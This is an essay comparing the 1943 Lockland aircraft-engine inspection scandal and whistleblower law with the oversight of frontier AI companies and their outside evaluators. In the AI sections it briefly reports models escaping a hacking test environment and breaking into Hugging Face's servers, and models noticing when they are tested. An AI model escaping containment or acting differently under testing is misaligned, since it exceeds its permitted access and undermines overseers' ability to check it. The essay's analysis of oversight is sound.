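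The weakness of the False Claims Act was that an informer could sue without knowing anything new. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 1943, electrical contractors around Pittsburgh had rigged bids on public works that the federal government helped pay for. A grand jury indicted them, they pleaded no contest, and the court fined them $54,000. Morris Marcus then sued them over the same bid rigging and won $315,000, made up of $203,000 in double damages and $2,000 for each of 56 projects.

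The government argued against Marcus, who it believed had simply copied the indictment. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, answered that the act did not require an informer to help discover the crime. He added that the suit would still leave the government with about $150,000, nearly three times the fines. Justice Robert Jackson dissented.

Attorney General Francis Biddle asked Congress to abolish private suits because people were racing to court with copies of the government's own indictments. The House agreed, but the Senate would only restrict the suits. The law Congress passed in December 1943 barred private suits based on information the government already had. It also cut the informer's share to at most 10 percent if the government took over the case and at most 25 percent if it did not.

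The new rule stopped the copyists, but it could also block suits by honest insiders. A worker who reported a fraud to the Army and later sued could lose because his own report had given the government the information. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out a Medicaid fraud case for this reason, even though the law had required Wisconsin, which brought the case, to report the fraud first. A wartime worker who wrote to Truman ran the same risk once the staff forwarded his letter to the War Department. Congress created this conflict between reporting and suing in the same year that steelworkers told the committee about faked tests.

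Few people used the False Claims Act until 1986, when Congress revived it after a run of scandals over Pentagon contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Congress raised damages to three times the government's loss. An informer now receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not, and can sue over facts already in the government's files. An employer who retaliates must take the worker back and pay double the lost wages. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days so that Justice Department investigators, who have legal powers, can examine the charge before the accused company or the press knows about it. By 2024 the government had recovered more than $75 billion under the revived act.

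The False Claims Act covers AI companies only when the government is paying. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of them lied about a model's test results to get paid, an employee could sue. But these companies sell mostly to private customers, and the act doesn't apply to a company that tells the truth about a dangerous model.

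### What the law protects at AI companies

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the company backed down after press coverage and that the law would have given him little help. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking, while the dangers they feared were still legal.

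California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier AI models from punishing certain employees who report that the company has broken the act or that its work creates a "catastrophic" risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

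However, SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. An engineer who finds a falsified test while repairing something else may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. An older California law already protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency, so "illusion" is too strong. The gap is for employees outside those risk jobs who report serious dangers that break no law.

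Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in whistleblower protection with an incident from the summer of 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No federal law would clearly have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government, and most state laws, apart from New York's, cover only reports of illegal acts. Under SB 53, the employee would have had to argue that the weakness could lead to something far worse than what happened.

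Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The phrase comes from the statute that covers federal employees, and courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. The bill would also void agreements that force workers into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly the same text, expanded to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section.

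One objection to such a broad standard is that reasonable people in AI research disagree about what is dangerous, so a worker who has lost an internal argument might take the company's secrets to the government. The word "specific" limits this risk, because a worker would have to point to a particular model, test or practice, not just express general alarm about AI.

None of these proposals had become law by the end of September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The defense bill is the most promising route because Congress passes one every year, usually in December. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws. Unless the final text makes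 an exception, California's workers could lose SB 53's protection, so it matters whether the draft includes a federal replacement.

### OpenAI and the three researchers

By 2 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI publicly confirmed the dismissals a week later, after the three had sent a letter to its safety oversight groups.

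According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved.

Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. METR had published a detailed report in late August. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.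 The letter also warned that how the company had talked about the dismissals was discouraging the remaining employees from disagreeing openly.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers sent and what permission they had. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since details of its models could help competitors or hackers, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But OpenAI acted as both accuser and judge, and only it has seen all the evidence. The Army also judged its own accusation of "insubordination", but in that case a Senate committee could call the inspectors and their superiors as witnesses and compare their accounts.

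Even if the three researchers were in the right, SB 53 probably would not help them, because METR is not a government authority or their supervisor or colleague. They also seem to have thought of the exchanges as ordinary work, so they had no reason to use a whistleblower channel. An employee who talks to an outside evaluator therefore depends on the employer's goodwill, even when the employer invited the evaluator.

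Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September 2026. In a post on X explaining why, he wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

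Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that its shares vest after six. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he criticized that company too, so it is hard to see his post as an attempt to help it.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners." He also said that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This is good evidence that the fear is common among people who know the technology well. But Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a particular wrong,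 so an investigator had little to look into, whereas an inspector's complaint about a rough bearing could send someone to examine it.

The resignation got attention in Washington. Two days after the post, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. The Associated Press thought lawmakers were responding partly to Coxon, but both senators cited the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself had disclosed in July.

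### Whether anyone could check

For an AI worker in California in late 2026, the options look roughly like this:

| What the worker reports | To whom | Legal protection | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken law | A government agency or a supervisor | Yes, for all employees | An agency can usually demand records |
| A legal but catastrophic danger | State attorney general, federal authority, supervisor or responsible colleague | SB 53, for risk staff only | Records, yes; the model itself, only with outside experts |
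| A lie to a federal customer | A federal court, in a sealed suit | Strong, with a share of the recovery | The Justice Department investigates |
| A lie to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission | Strong, with possible rewards | The commission can demand records |
| A serious danger below SB 53's threshold | Congress, the press or the public | Weak | Congress can subpoena records but has no laboratory |
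| Any concern | An outside evaluator such as METR | Only what the employer allows | Yes, if the employer grants access |

Whistleblower protection is strongest for people who report financial fraud, because Congress has usually written whistleblower laws after financial scandals. The accounting fraud at Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

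Checking a complaint about an AI model is also harder than checking one about an engine. When an inspector said an engine was bad, the Army, which owned the engine or was about to, could take it apart. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay on the company's computers. An investigator who obtained every email about a disputed test would still need access to the model, and people able to run it, to find out whether the test had been fair. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen allies complained that lawmakers had no "meaningful insight into what these models can do" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

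The European Commission is an exception because it can now evaluate a model without the company's consent. Its AI Office has also accepted anonymous reports since late 2025. European whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the EU's AI Act, but a researcher in San Francisco would find it very hard to use them to get a job back.

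## Army inspectors inside an engine plant at Lockland, Ohio

In January 1943, several Army inspectors at an aircraft engine plant in Lockland, Ohio, just outside Cincinnati, complained to the Truman Committee that the plant was delivering faulty engines to the government. As resident inspectors, they had the right to refuse bad parts, but they told the senators that doing so did no good and that they could lose their jobs for it.

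### The plant and its Class A rating

Wright Aeronautical, which ran the plant, was the engine division of Curtiss-Wright, the country's second-largest war contractor after General Motors. The factory cost $141 million, according to Time, and admirers in 1941 called it the largest single-story industrial plant in the world. It made the R-2600, a 1,600-horsepower engine that the Army used in its B-25 bomber and the Navy in its TBF-1 torpedo plane. The design was good, and the B-25s that raided Japan in April 1942 flew on it. HistoryNet puts the trouble down to inexperienced managers and badly trained workers in an enormous new plant, who had to meet impossible schedules while tolerances kept changing. (A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from the size on the drawing.)

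The Army Air Forces did not inspect every plant equally closely. A company that had shown it could do good work received a Class A rating, which left most inspection to the manufacturer while a small Army staff made spot checks. Wright got the rating once Lockland was producing in quantity. The explanation of what went wrong next comes from the Senate report of July 1943, which Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) quotes. When the Army awarded the rating, a very capable man ran the company's own inspection. He left soon afterward, and Wright kept the rating. (The case history is the work of the Army's own historians at Wright Field, the Air Forces' engineering center near Dayton, so it leans toward the Army's side, though it prints several figures that embarrass the Army.)

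The rating was supposed to describe the company, but the good work behind it depended heavily on one man. Nothing seems to have prompted the Army to review the rating when he left, and the few inspectors it kept in the plant would have had difficulty noticing a slow decline. Withdrawing the rating would also have required more inspectors, and General Echols of the Air Forces wrote in July 1943 that every rapidly expanding aircraft plant had trouble getting enough trained ones. A Class A rating therefore saved the Army the most labor in the big new plants, where the company's own inspectors were likely to have the least experience.

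### How the inspectors lost their independence

When an Army inspector tried to reject material, a Wright executive would insist that it was "important to the company." If the inspector held firm, Wright could appeal to the inspector's supervisor, to an Air Forces technical adviser, or to Wright Field. According to HistoryNet's summary of the testimony, the company won every time.

Such appeals can be reasonable, because inspectors make mistakes and an engineer may know that a part with a harmless blemish will work. The claim that inspectors lost "every time" also comes from the inspectors themselves, who were likely to remember their defeats. But if it is even roughly right, an inspector at Lockland had little reason to refuse anything the company wanted to ship. Advice from the Army's own specialists was suspect too. A civilian who advised the Air Forces on Wright engines admitted in 1944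 that he had lost his job after company officials "wined and dined" him.

The Senate report, quoted in Time's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943), found that the Air Forces had transferred inspectors because they "absolutely refused to accept material which they knew to be faulty." Supervisors threatened to transfer others if they would not accept engines that were leaking gasoline. One inspector who wrote an honest report on the plant immediately lost his right to enter any Wright factory. Wright could not transfer Army employees itself, so it had to exert influence through Army supervisors, who wanted engines as much as the company did.

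Wright also barred the Army's inspectors from using its precision instruments, so they had to judge parts by eye. The company said they lacked the training, particularly for the device that measured the hardness of the drivetrain gears. That was a fair worry, but the Army could have trained its inspectors or bought its own instruments. Nobody can judge a gear's hardness by eye, and it was an open secret in the plant that Wright was faking the hardness tests.

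The inspectors also could not stamp rejected parts as rejected. According to HistoryNet, Wright wanted to sell those parts to commercial and foreign buyers who would not know they had been rejected. Without a stamp, only the paperwork distinguished a bad part from a good one, and the Senate report found that Wright had been forging inspection reports.

Arthur Nutt, Wright's head of engineering, gave a different account in his private papers, which sithomas transcribed for an aviation history forum (*Lockland Investigation*, 2023). Nutt wrote that an Army inspector had rejected a small gear because a drop of acid had fallen on it while someone was etching the part number. The department's foreman took the gear to the chief Army inspector, who accepted it without question. According to Nutt, the Army later transferred the first inspector, who, Nutt had heard, was always in trouble, and the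 man went to his congressman. On his copy of the Senate report, Nutt wrote that its purpose was to help Truman become vice president.

Nutt may have been right about the gear. But by his own account, a foreman went over an inspector's head and immediately got his way, and the Army then moved the inspector to another plant. This is what the inspectors said used to happen. One man's grudge also cannot explain the testimony of sixteen witnesses or the findings of the Army's own board.

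### From the complaints to the July report

The Truman Committee's staff made a preliminary check and found "considerable basis for the complaints." They also concluded that, if the charges were true, senior people in the company and the Army should have known. The committee then told Wright and the Air Forces about the allegations, following its usual practice of asking the responsible agency first.

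The Army sent Brigadier General Bennett Meyers, who was disgraced after the war, and he announced that he could find nothing wrong. According to HistoryNet, Meyers either lied or let his own inspectors fool him. The Senate report later accused a group of Air Forces officials of trying to intimidate witnesses and making false statements under oath. It named Lieutenant Colonel Frank Greulich, the Air Forces' chief inspector, as their apparent leader. An inquiry that relied on Greulich's organization for its facts was unlikely to find much against it.

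A Senate subcommittee held hearings in Cincinnati in April 1943, where Army, government and company inspectors testified about bad material and skipped inspections. According to Time, the committee took 1,300 pages of testimony on the plant. One observer complained of hearing a lieutenant colonel, a major and several senior civilians tell "entirely contradictory stories."

Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary of war for air, quickly asked Senator Homer Ferguson "for authority to take corrective steps." Lovett hardly needed a senator's permission to inspect a plant working for the Army, so the request shows how much the committee's standing had changed the situation. Ferguson, Harley Kilgore of West Virginia and Monrad Wallgren agreed to an inspection but asked Lovett not to punish anyone until they had finished.

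Lovett's board met at the plant on 9 April. One group questioned company and government staff and checked whether they had told the truth, while another examined the engineering and inspection. Within two days the board criticized the company's management and the Air Forces' supervision, and called the state of much of the plant "a disgrace to the company and to the Air Forces." On 17 April it reported "unsafe material" in finished engines that were ready to ship. On 22 April the Air Forces cut the plant's rating from A to B.

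In thirteen days, the Army found and acted on faults that it had missed in the first three months of the year. Both inquiries examined the same plant, but the second group had the testimony to work from, answered to an official in Washington, and knew that senators would read the result.

Lieutenant General William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, headed the Air Forces' investigation, according to Time. He concluded that "careless inspection existed" but that the evidence did not support the feeling among some people in the plant that many defective engines had gone out. The committee called this "wishful thinking" and pointed out that Knudsen's people had arrived after others had told Wright about its worst offenses. The objection is reasonable because the company had weeks to tidy up. Still, Knudsen's conclusion is compatible with the board's discovery of unsafe material,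 since the engines the board described were still at the plant.

In July the committee published its report, which was mostly Wallgren's work. It charged that Wright had caused the government to accept substandard material by falsifying tests, destroying records and forging inspection reports. It also called Curtiss-Wright's overall performance "creditable," and HistoryNet's account suggests that the senators had toned the report down.

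Guy Vaughan, the president of Curtiss-Wright, said Wright had never sold products "known to the company" to contain defective parts. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, also played the report down and denied that any engines "known to be defective" had gone into service. Both denials depend on the word "known," because a company that faked its hardness tests could truthfully say it did not know which gears were soft.

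Vaughan had already demanded to know, in front of the committee, what was wrong with three engines that inspectors had rejected after Wright had crated them for shipping. One lacked a locking wire on a gear, another had corroded cylinders, and the third had a broken gear tooth and a dead magneto, the device that supplies the spark. Vaughan replied that he did not consider these engines defective.

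### How bad the engines were

The most quoted figure is that more than 25 percent of the engines built at Lockland failed in at least one major part during a three-hour test run. The test caught these failures, so the figure shows how badly the plant built engines but not how many bad ones it shipped. With so many failures, the plant needed a very good test, but it had cut its test short. After the hearings, the Air Forces' district supervisor ordered Wright to restore the original running time, which doubled the total.

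Engines did worse in the longer test, in which the plant ran randomly chosen ones for 150 hours to check their quality. HistoryNet reports that, according to the committee, no engine had completed this test since 1941, and one had failed after 28 hours. The Army kept accepting engines anyway.

In May 1943 the Army also ordered better inspection of spare parts and weekly reports on the results. About 30 percent of the parts it rechecked were outside the blueprint tolerances. Not all of these were necessarily dangerous, since a part can be slightly the wrong size and still work. But the previous inspection had not enforced those tolerances, and a mechanic at an airfield in the Pacific could not count on a new part fitting.

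The best evidence on the other side is how the engines held up in use. In July 1943 Patterson and Lovett asked for a check on all the engines Wright had built before the investigation. The Materiel Command, the Air Forces' branch for buying and engineering, followed up the engines Lockland had made between 18 January and 18 April, which had flown an average of 669.4 hours. It separately studied 100 engines made just before 18 April, which had run an average of more than 775 hours. The Materiel Command concluded that the engines had performed satisfactorily.

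These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that Lockland's engines were death traps, but an average can hide a few disastrous failures. If five of the 100 engines had failed after ten hours, the other 95 would have needed to average only about 815 hours to give the same result.

The engines in the study may also have been better than the ones the inspectors complained about. The Army had ordered its people to trace and inspect every Lockland engine delivered in the three months before 17 March, a period that includes two of the three months in the larger group. If they repaired the faults they found, the study measured repaired engines. The 100 engines came off the line around the time senators were hearing witnesses and Lovett's board was touring the plant. The Materiel Command was also judging work that its own chief of inspection, Greulich, had overseen.

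The Navy's chief of aeronautics accepted that the irregularities needed correcting, but thought the loss of output from the cleanup was out of proportion to them. He wanted assurance about future deliveries and said that the engines were giving satisfactory service, especially in torpedo planes in the South Pacific and in the Army's B-25s around the world.

| Month in 1943 | Engines scheduled | Engines completed | Shortfall |
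|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1,800 | 1,481 | 18 percent |
| May | 1,700 | 829 | 51 percent |

The plant fell 1,190 engines short in two months, enough for almost 600 twin-engine B-25s with no spares. Output kept falling, and some time after the July report, Time magazine wrote that production was 85 percent below its March peak and that the previous month's output was one-thirteenth of what the plant was supposed to be able to make.

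The Army did not accept that stricter rules were to blame. General Branshaw wrote to Wright that there had been "no change in the standards of acceptability of aircraft engines," and Major Ainsley Stuart, an inspector at the plant, told the company to drop its "attitude of stalling." If Branshaw was right, many of the engines Lockland had been shipping could not have met the standards. But part of the drop may have come from the company stalling, as Stuart thought, and from inspectors starting to reject good parts out of fear. Time reported rumors that the committee had planted undercover agents in Lockland and other plants and had terrified the inspectors.

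The Navy knew more than the senators did about how the engines performed in service, but it also had a strong interest in getting more of them. Its judgment that most were sound fits the service study. No one, including the Navy, could have known this in April, because the plant's test records were false and its long test had not passed an engine in over a year. Both branches were lucky that the R-2600 could tolerate so much bad work.

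### The court-martial and the civil suit

The Army tried three officers in Cincinnati in April 1944: Greulich, Major Walter Ryan, who had been chief inspection officer for the region, and Major William Bruckmann, who had been the Army's resident representative at Lockland. The court visited the departments that witnesses had described, and the prosecution planned to call Kilgore and Ferguson. Company technicians admitted falsifying laboratory tests on a supervisor's orders, and the court also heard that Army inspectors had passed parts they believed to be defective. The officers argued in part that they had trusted their inspectors' judgment and had let them raise complaints at meetings, but an inspector who had lost his appeals and seen colleagues transferred would have gained little by complaining there.

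On 26 April the eleven-member court found all three guilty of neglecting their duty in the year that ended on 30 March 1943. It sentenced them to dismissal from the service. The Cincinnati Enquirer (1944) reported that the court acquitted them of conspiring with each other and with seven named civilians to subvert the inspection, and of lying to the senators. That acquittal contradicts the Senate report, which had accused Greulich's group of making false statements under oath. The committee could publish its own conclusions, but a conviction required the votes of at least two-thirds of the court. Defense counsel claimed that the verdict completely vindicated the men's honesty, which overstated what the court had found.

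The verdict prompted another complaint to the committee. Rohan (1944), of Racine, Wisconsin, clipped the wire story and mailed it to Truman with a plea to investigate invasion tugs he had found dangerous.

The company faced lighter consequences. In the same month as the Senate report, the Justice Department sued Wright and eight of its officers in Trenton, New Jersey, for damages over what it called unsatisfactory materials. HistoryNet writes that the government never pursued the suit. The committee had also recommended that the government renegotiate all of Curtiss-Wright's contracts, but this did not happen. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission thinks the report left a lasting distrust between the company and the government, which may have contributed to the company's decline as an aircraft maker after the war.

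The Army punished the officers who had failed to check the work, but nobody punished the people who had faked the tests. This was partly because the Army could discipline its own officers without Wright's cooperation and still depended on Wright for engines.

### What Truman said later

Truman told the story more dramatically as time passed. He said that he and a couple of senators had gone to Lockland and "condemned 400 or 500 of those engines," and that he had sent "a couple of generals" to Leavenworth, the Army prison in Kansas. No general stood trial, and Congress had given the committee no power to condemn engines. A report by Lovett's board identified the unsafe material in the finished engines.

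HistoryNet corrects Truman about the generals but writes that Greulich and the other two officers went to Leavenworth, which conflicts with newspaper reports of the trial. The court sentenced the three officers only to dismissal, and the generals who reviewed the sentences could reduce them but not increase them.

The most important claim about Lockland is that its engines killed people. In March 1943 Truman promised to look into reports that defective engines had caused 30 percent of war plane crashes, according to the news story *U.S. Steel Tests*. That figure, even if correct, would have covered engines from every manufacturer. Truman later said he had "no doubt that a lot of kids in training planes were killed" by Lockland's engines, and the Levin Center still lists the deaths of student pilots among the committee's findings.

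Nobody has tied a particular crash to a Lockland engine. HistoryNet objects that no training plane used the 1,600-horsepower R-2600. This is true of aircraft designed as trainers, but the Army also trained crews in B-25s, which used that engine, so the objection does not fully refute the claim. In October 1943 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, gave the senators a private report on an extensive study of aviation accidents. The Truman Committee (1943) announced that many of the figures had to stay secret, so the public could not check the 30 percent claim against them.

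Bad engines quite likely killed some people, given how many engines the plant built and how it tested them. But that is an inference from the state of the plant, and the service study suggests that the number was small. Many people know the case through Arthur Miller's play *All My Sons* (1947), about a manufacturer whose cracked cylinder heads bring down 21 P-40 fighters, which did not use the R-2600.

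### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Several bodies now inspect frontier AI models somewhat as the Army inspectors checked engines at Lockland. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British science ministry, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. METR is independent of both governments. These bodies mostly test models that companies lend them, often shortly before release. Only the European Commission can insist on testing a model.

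| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who settles a disagreement | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army inspectors at Lockland | The Army | The Army's contract, but Wright kept the instruments | Army superiors, who sided with Wright | In practice, only the Senate committee |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The company, by agreement | The company | The institute, leaving out sensitive details |
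| METR | Mostly donors | The company, by agreement | The company | METR, within its confidentiality agreements |
| CAISI | The US government | The company, by agreement, unless anyone can download the model | The company | The center |
| European Commission | The European Union | The law | The EU's courts | The Commission |

Public money did not keep the Lockland inspectors independent. The Army paid them, but it also wanted engines, and supervisors under pressure for output found it easier to overrule an inspector than to argue with the manufacturer. Governments that test AI models have mixed motives too. In 2025 the British science ministry signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI while its own institute was testing their models. That June the U.S. Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name and made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. METR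 does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from them.

Most AI evaluators have weaker access than the Army's inspectors had. The inspectors were in the plant under the contract, and the company could not remove them all. An AI company can stop lending its models, and it decides which version evaluators see and for how long. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on the company's written assurances about the model and its training, and could not check them all. OpenAI may well have answered honestly, but METR was in much the same position as the Army's inspectors when Wright gave them its readings of gear hardness.

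CAISI had no such trouble in September 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the weights, so the center downloaded them, ran its own tests and released a critical report without asking the company's permission.

An Army inspector could refuse an engine, and Wright then had to get somebody to overrule him. Among these AI evaluators, only the European Commission can restrict a model or fine its maker. The others give the company their findings and the company decides whether to release the model, so it has nothing to appeal. These evaluators don't face the pressure that the Lockland inspectors felt over every rejected gear, but they do face pressure over access, since an evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get the next model. The company's own staff can also come under pressure, as OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak suggests if his account of his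 exchanges with METR is right.

Evaluators cannot reject a model, so their main power is to tell other people what they found. When the UK institute began testing models, it said it would publish selected results and withhold proprietary or sensitive material. METR works under confidentiality agreements, and it disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. It said this was not true of any other report on its website. Some review is reasonable, since an evaluator might accidentally reveal a trade secret or a dangerous technique. But a company that can approve the whole text can also remove a criticism, and readers would have no way to tell.

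Some people want to go further and place embedded evaluators inside the companies. These are outside assessors with continuing access to models and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included them in the legislation he outlined in November 2026. The main argument for them is that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, so a test just before release comes too late to catch what happens in that time. Somebody who is there every day also learns how the company works and who does its safety testing. An outsider who formed a good opinion of OpenAI's safety research in early 2024 would have been thinking of a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both men left that May, and the company dissolved the team. An embedded evaluator would have known what that meant for the next round of tests, while a visiting one might not have, much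 as an alert Army inspector might have asked for a new look at Wright's rating when the company's chief inspector left.

Lockland is the argument against stationing inspectors inside AI companies. People who work in a company's building for years come to depend on its goodwill, and in AI they may also hope for a job there, since evaluators and companies hire from the same small group of researchers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly addresses this problem by keeping resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant but moving them on after at most seven years. At Lockland the Army moved inspectors when they refused bad parts, so a transfer was a punishment. A fixed schedule keeps supervisors from using transfers to get rid of difficult inspectors.

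Embedded evaluators would also need to run their own tests on the company's computers, without the company choosing which results they see. If the law lets them object to a release, someone outside both the company and the evaluators' chain of command should hear the company's appeals and publish how many it wins. Wright won its appeals without exception, and the matter stayed inside the Army until the inspectors wrote to a senator.

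## Faked tests, sampling and what a passed test proves

Wright's staff at Lockland faked the hardness tests on engine gears, and the Army's inspectors had no instruments of their own to repeat them. In the same years, employees of other companies faked tests on steel plate, electrical cable and ammunition. The government took all three cases to court and won only the cable case, in which customers had already found the goods faulty. In the other two, the government could show that people cheated on the tests, but not that the steel or the cartridges were bad.

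### How buyers accepted steel, cable and cartridges

A steel mill made its steel in furnace-loads called heats. It numbered each heat, analyzed a small sample for carbon, sulfur and other elements, and entered the result in a book. After rolling the steel into plates, it cut strips from some of them and pulled each strip in a machine until it broke. The force that broke the strip, divided by the area of its cross-section, gave the steel's tensile strength, which had to be about 60,000 pounds per square inch for ship plate. The mill then certified that the plates met the specification, and a shipyard hundreds of miles away relied on the certificate.

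Outside surveyors were responsible for overseeing this. John Lyle Wilson of the American Bureau of Shipping told a Truman Committee hearing in New York that there were too few qualified surveyors. As a result, the New York Journal-American reported, the reliability of the steel in Liberty ships depended almost wholly on the steelmakers' integrity.

The main worry with insulated cable was that current would leak through the covering. The manufacturer measured the insulation's electrical resistance, and wire that passed got an inspection label.

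Cartridges got far more checking. *United States v. United States Cartridge Co* (1950), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, describes the work at the St. Louis Ordnance Plant, which the government owned and the United States Cartridge Company ran for a fixed fee. Making a cartridge took 70 operations, with 52 inspections along the way, and about a quarter of the plant's 30,000 workers inspected and tested. Each bullet inspector looked at about one bullet a second. A machine gauged and weighed each finished round, and another inspector looked it over. The Army's Ordnance Department then took a small sample from each skid, a platform holding about 10,000 rounds, and could examine, measure and fire the sampled rounds. Ordnance could accept the skid as Grade A, mark it down to Grade B or reject it, and the contract made its decision final.

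Some tests destroy the item tested, such as pulling a strip of steel until it breaks or firing a cartridge, so the buyer has to judge the whole batch from a sample.

### The arithmetic of a sample

Sampling inspection means accepting or rejecting a whole batch on the number of defects in a sample. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out plans for it in the 1920s, and Army Ordnance adopted sampling tables during the war. A plan has two numbers: *n*, the size of the sample, and *c*, the most defects the buyer will tolerate in it. If a fraction *p* of the batch is defective and the sample is random, the chance that the batch passes is

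P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for k = 0, 1, … c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. Each term is the chance of finding exactly *k* defects. Take a sample of 100 with at most 2 defects allowed, from a batch that is 1 percent defective. The chances of finding no defects, one defect and two defects are 36.6, 37.0 and 18.5 percent, so the batch passes 92 percent of the time.

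| Share of the batch that is defective | Chance of passing (n = 100, c = 2) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 percent | 92 percent |
| 2 percent | 68 percent |
| 3 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 percent | 12 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.2 percent |

This plan rejects 8 percent of batches that are 1 percent defective, which hurts the producer, and accepts 12 percent of batches that are 5 percent defective, which hurts the buyer. A larger sample can reduce both errors. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much bigger than the sample, so a hundred rounds are about as good a guide to a lot of 200,000 as to a skid of 10,000.

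For dangerous products, the buyer may want no failures at all. If a product's failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians use as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because a product with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million.

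These calculations assume that somebody draws the sample at random from the goods the buyer will get, measures it honestly, and does not just try again after a bad result. Employees in the three cases broke every condition.

### Steel plate from the Irvin Works

In March 1943, the Truman Committee heard from employees of the Irvin Works, a mill near Pittsburgh that rolled plate for Carnegie-Illinois Steel, a subsidiary of U.S. Steel. According to Steel (1943), a trade magazine sympathetic to the company, George Dye, who had supervised inspection at the works since 1939, signed a statement that he had known since July 1942 that the mill was shipping "badly laminated and piped plates" to Navy and merchant shipyards. Laminations and pipes are splits and cavities inside the metal. Dye had complained to several superiors. The chief metallurgist, William McGarrity, told him to reject all the bad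 plates, but Dye later got instructions to go easy on rejections, apparently from John McConnell, a lower-ranking metallurgist.

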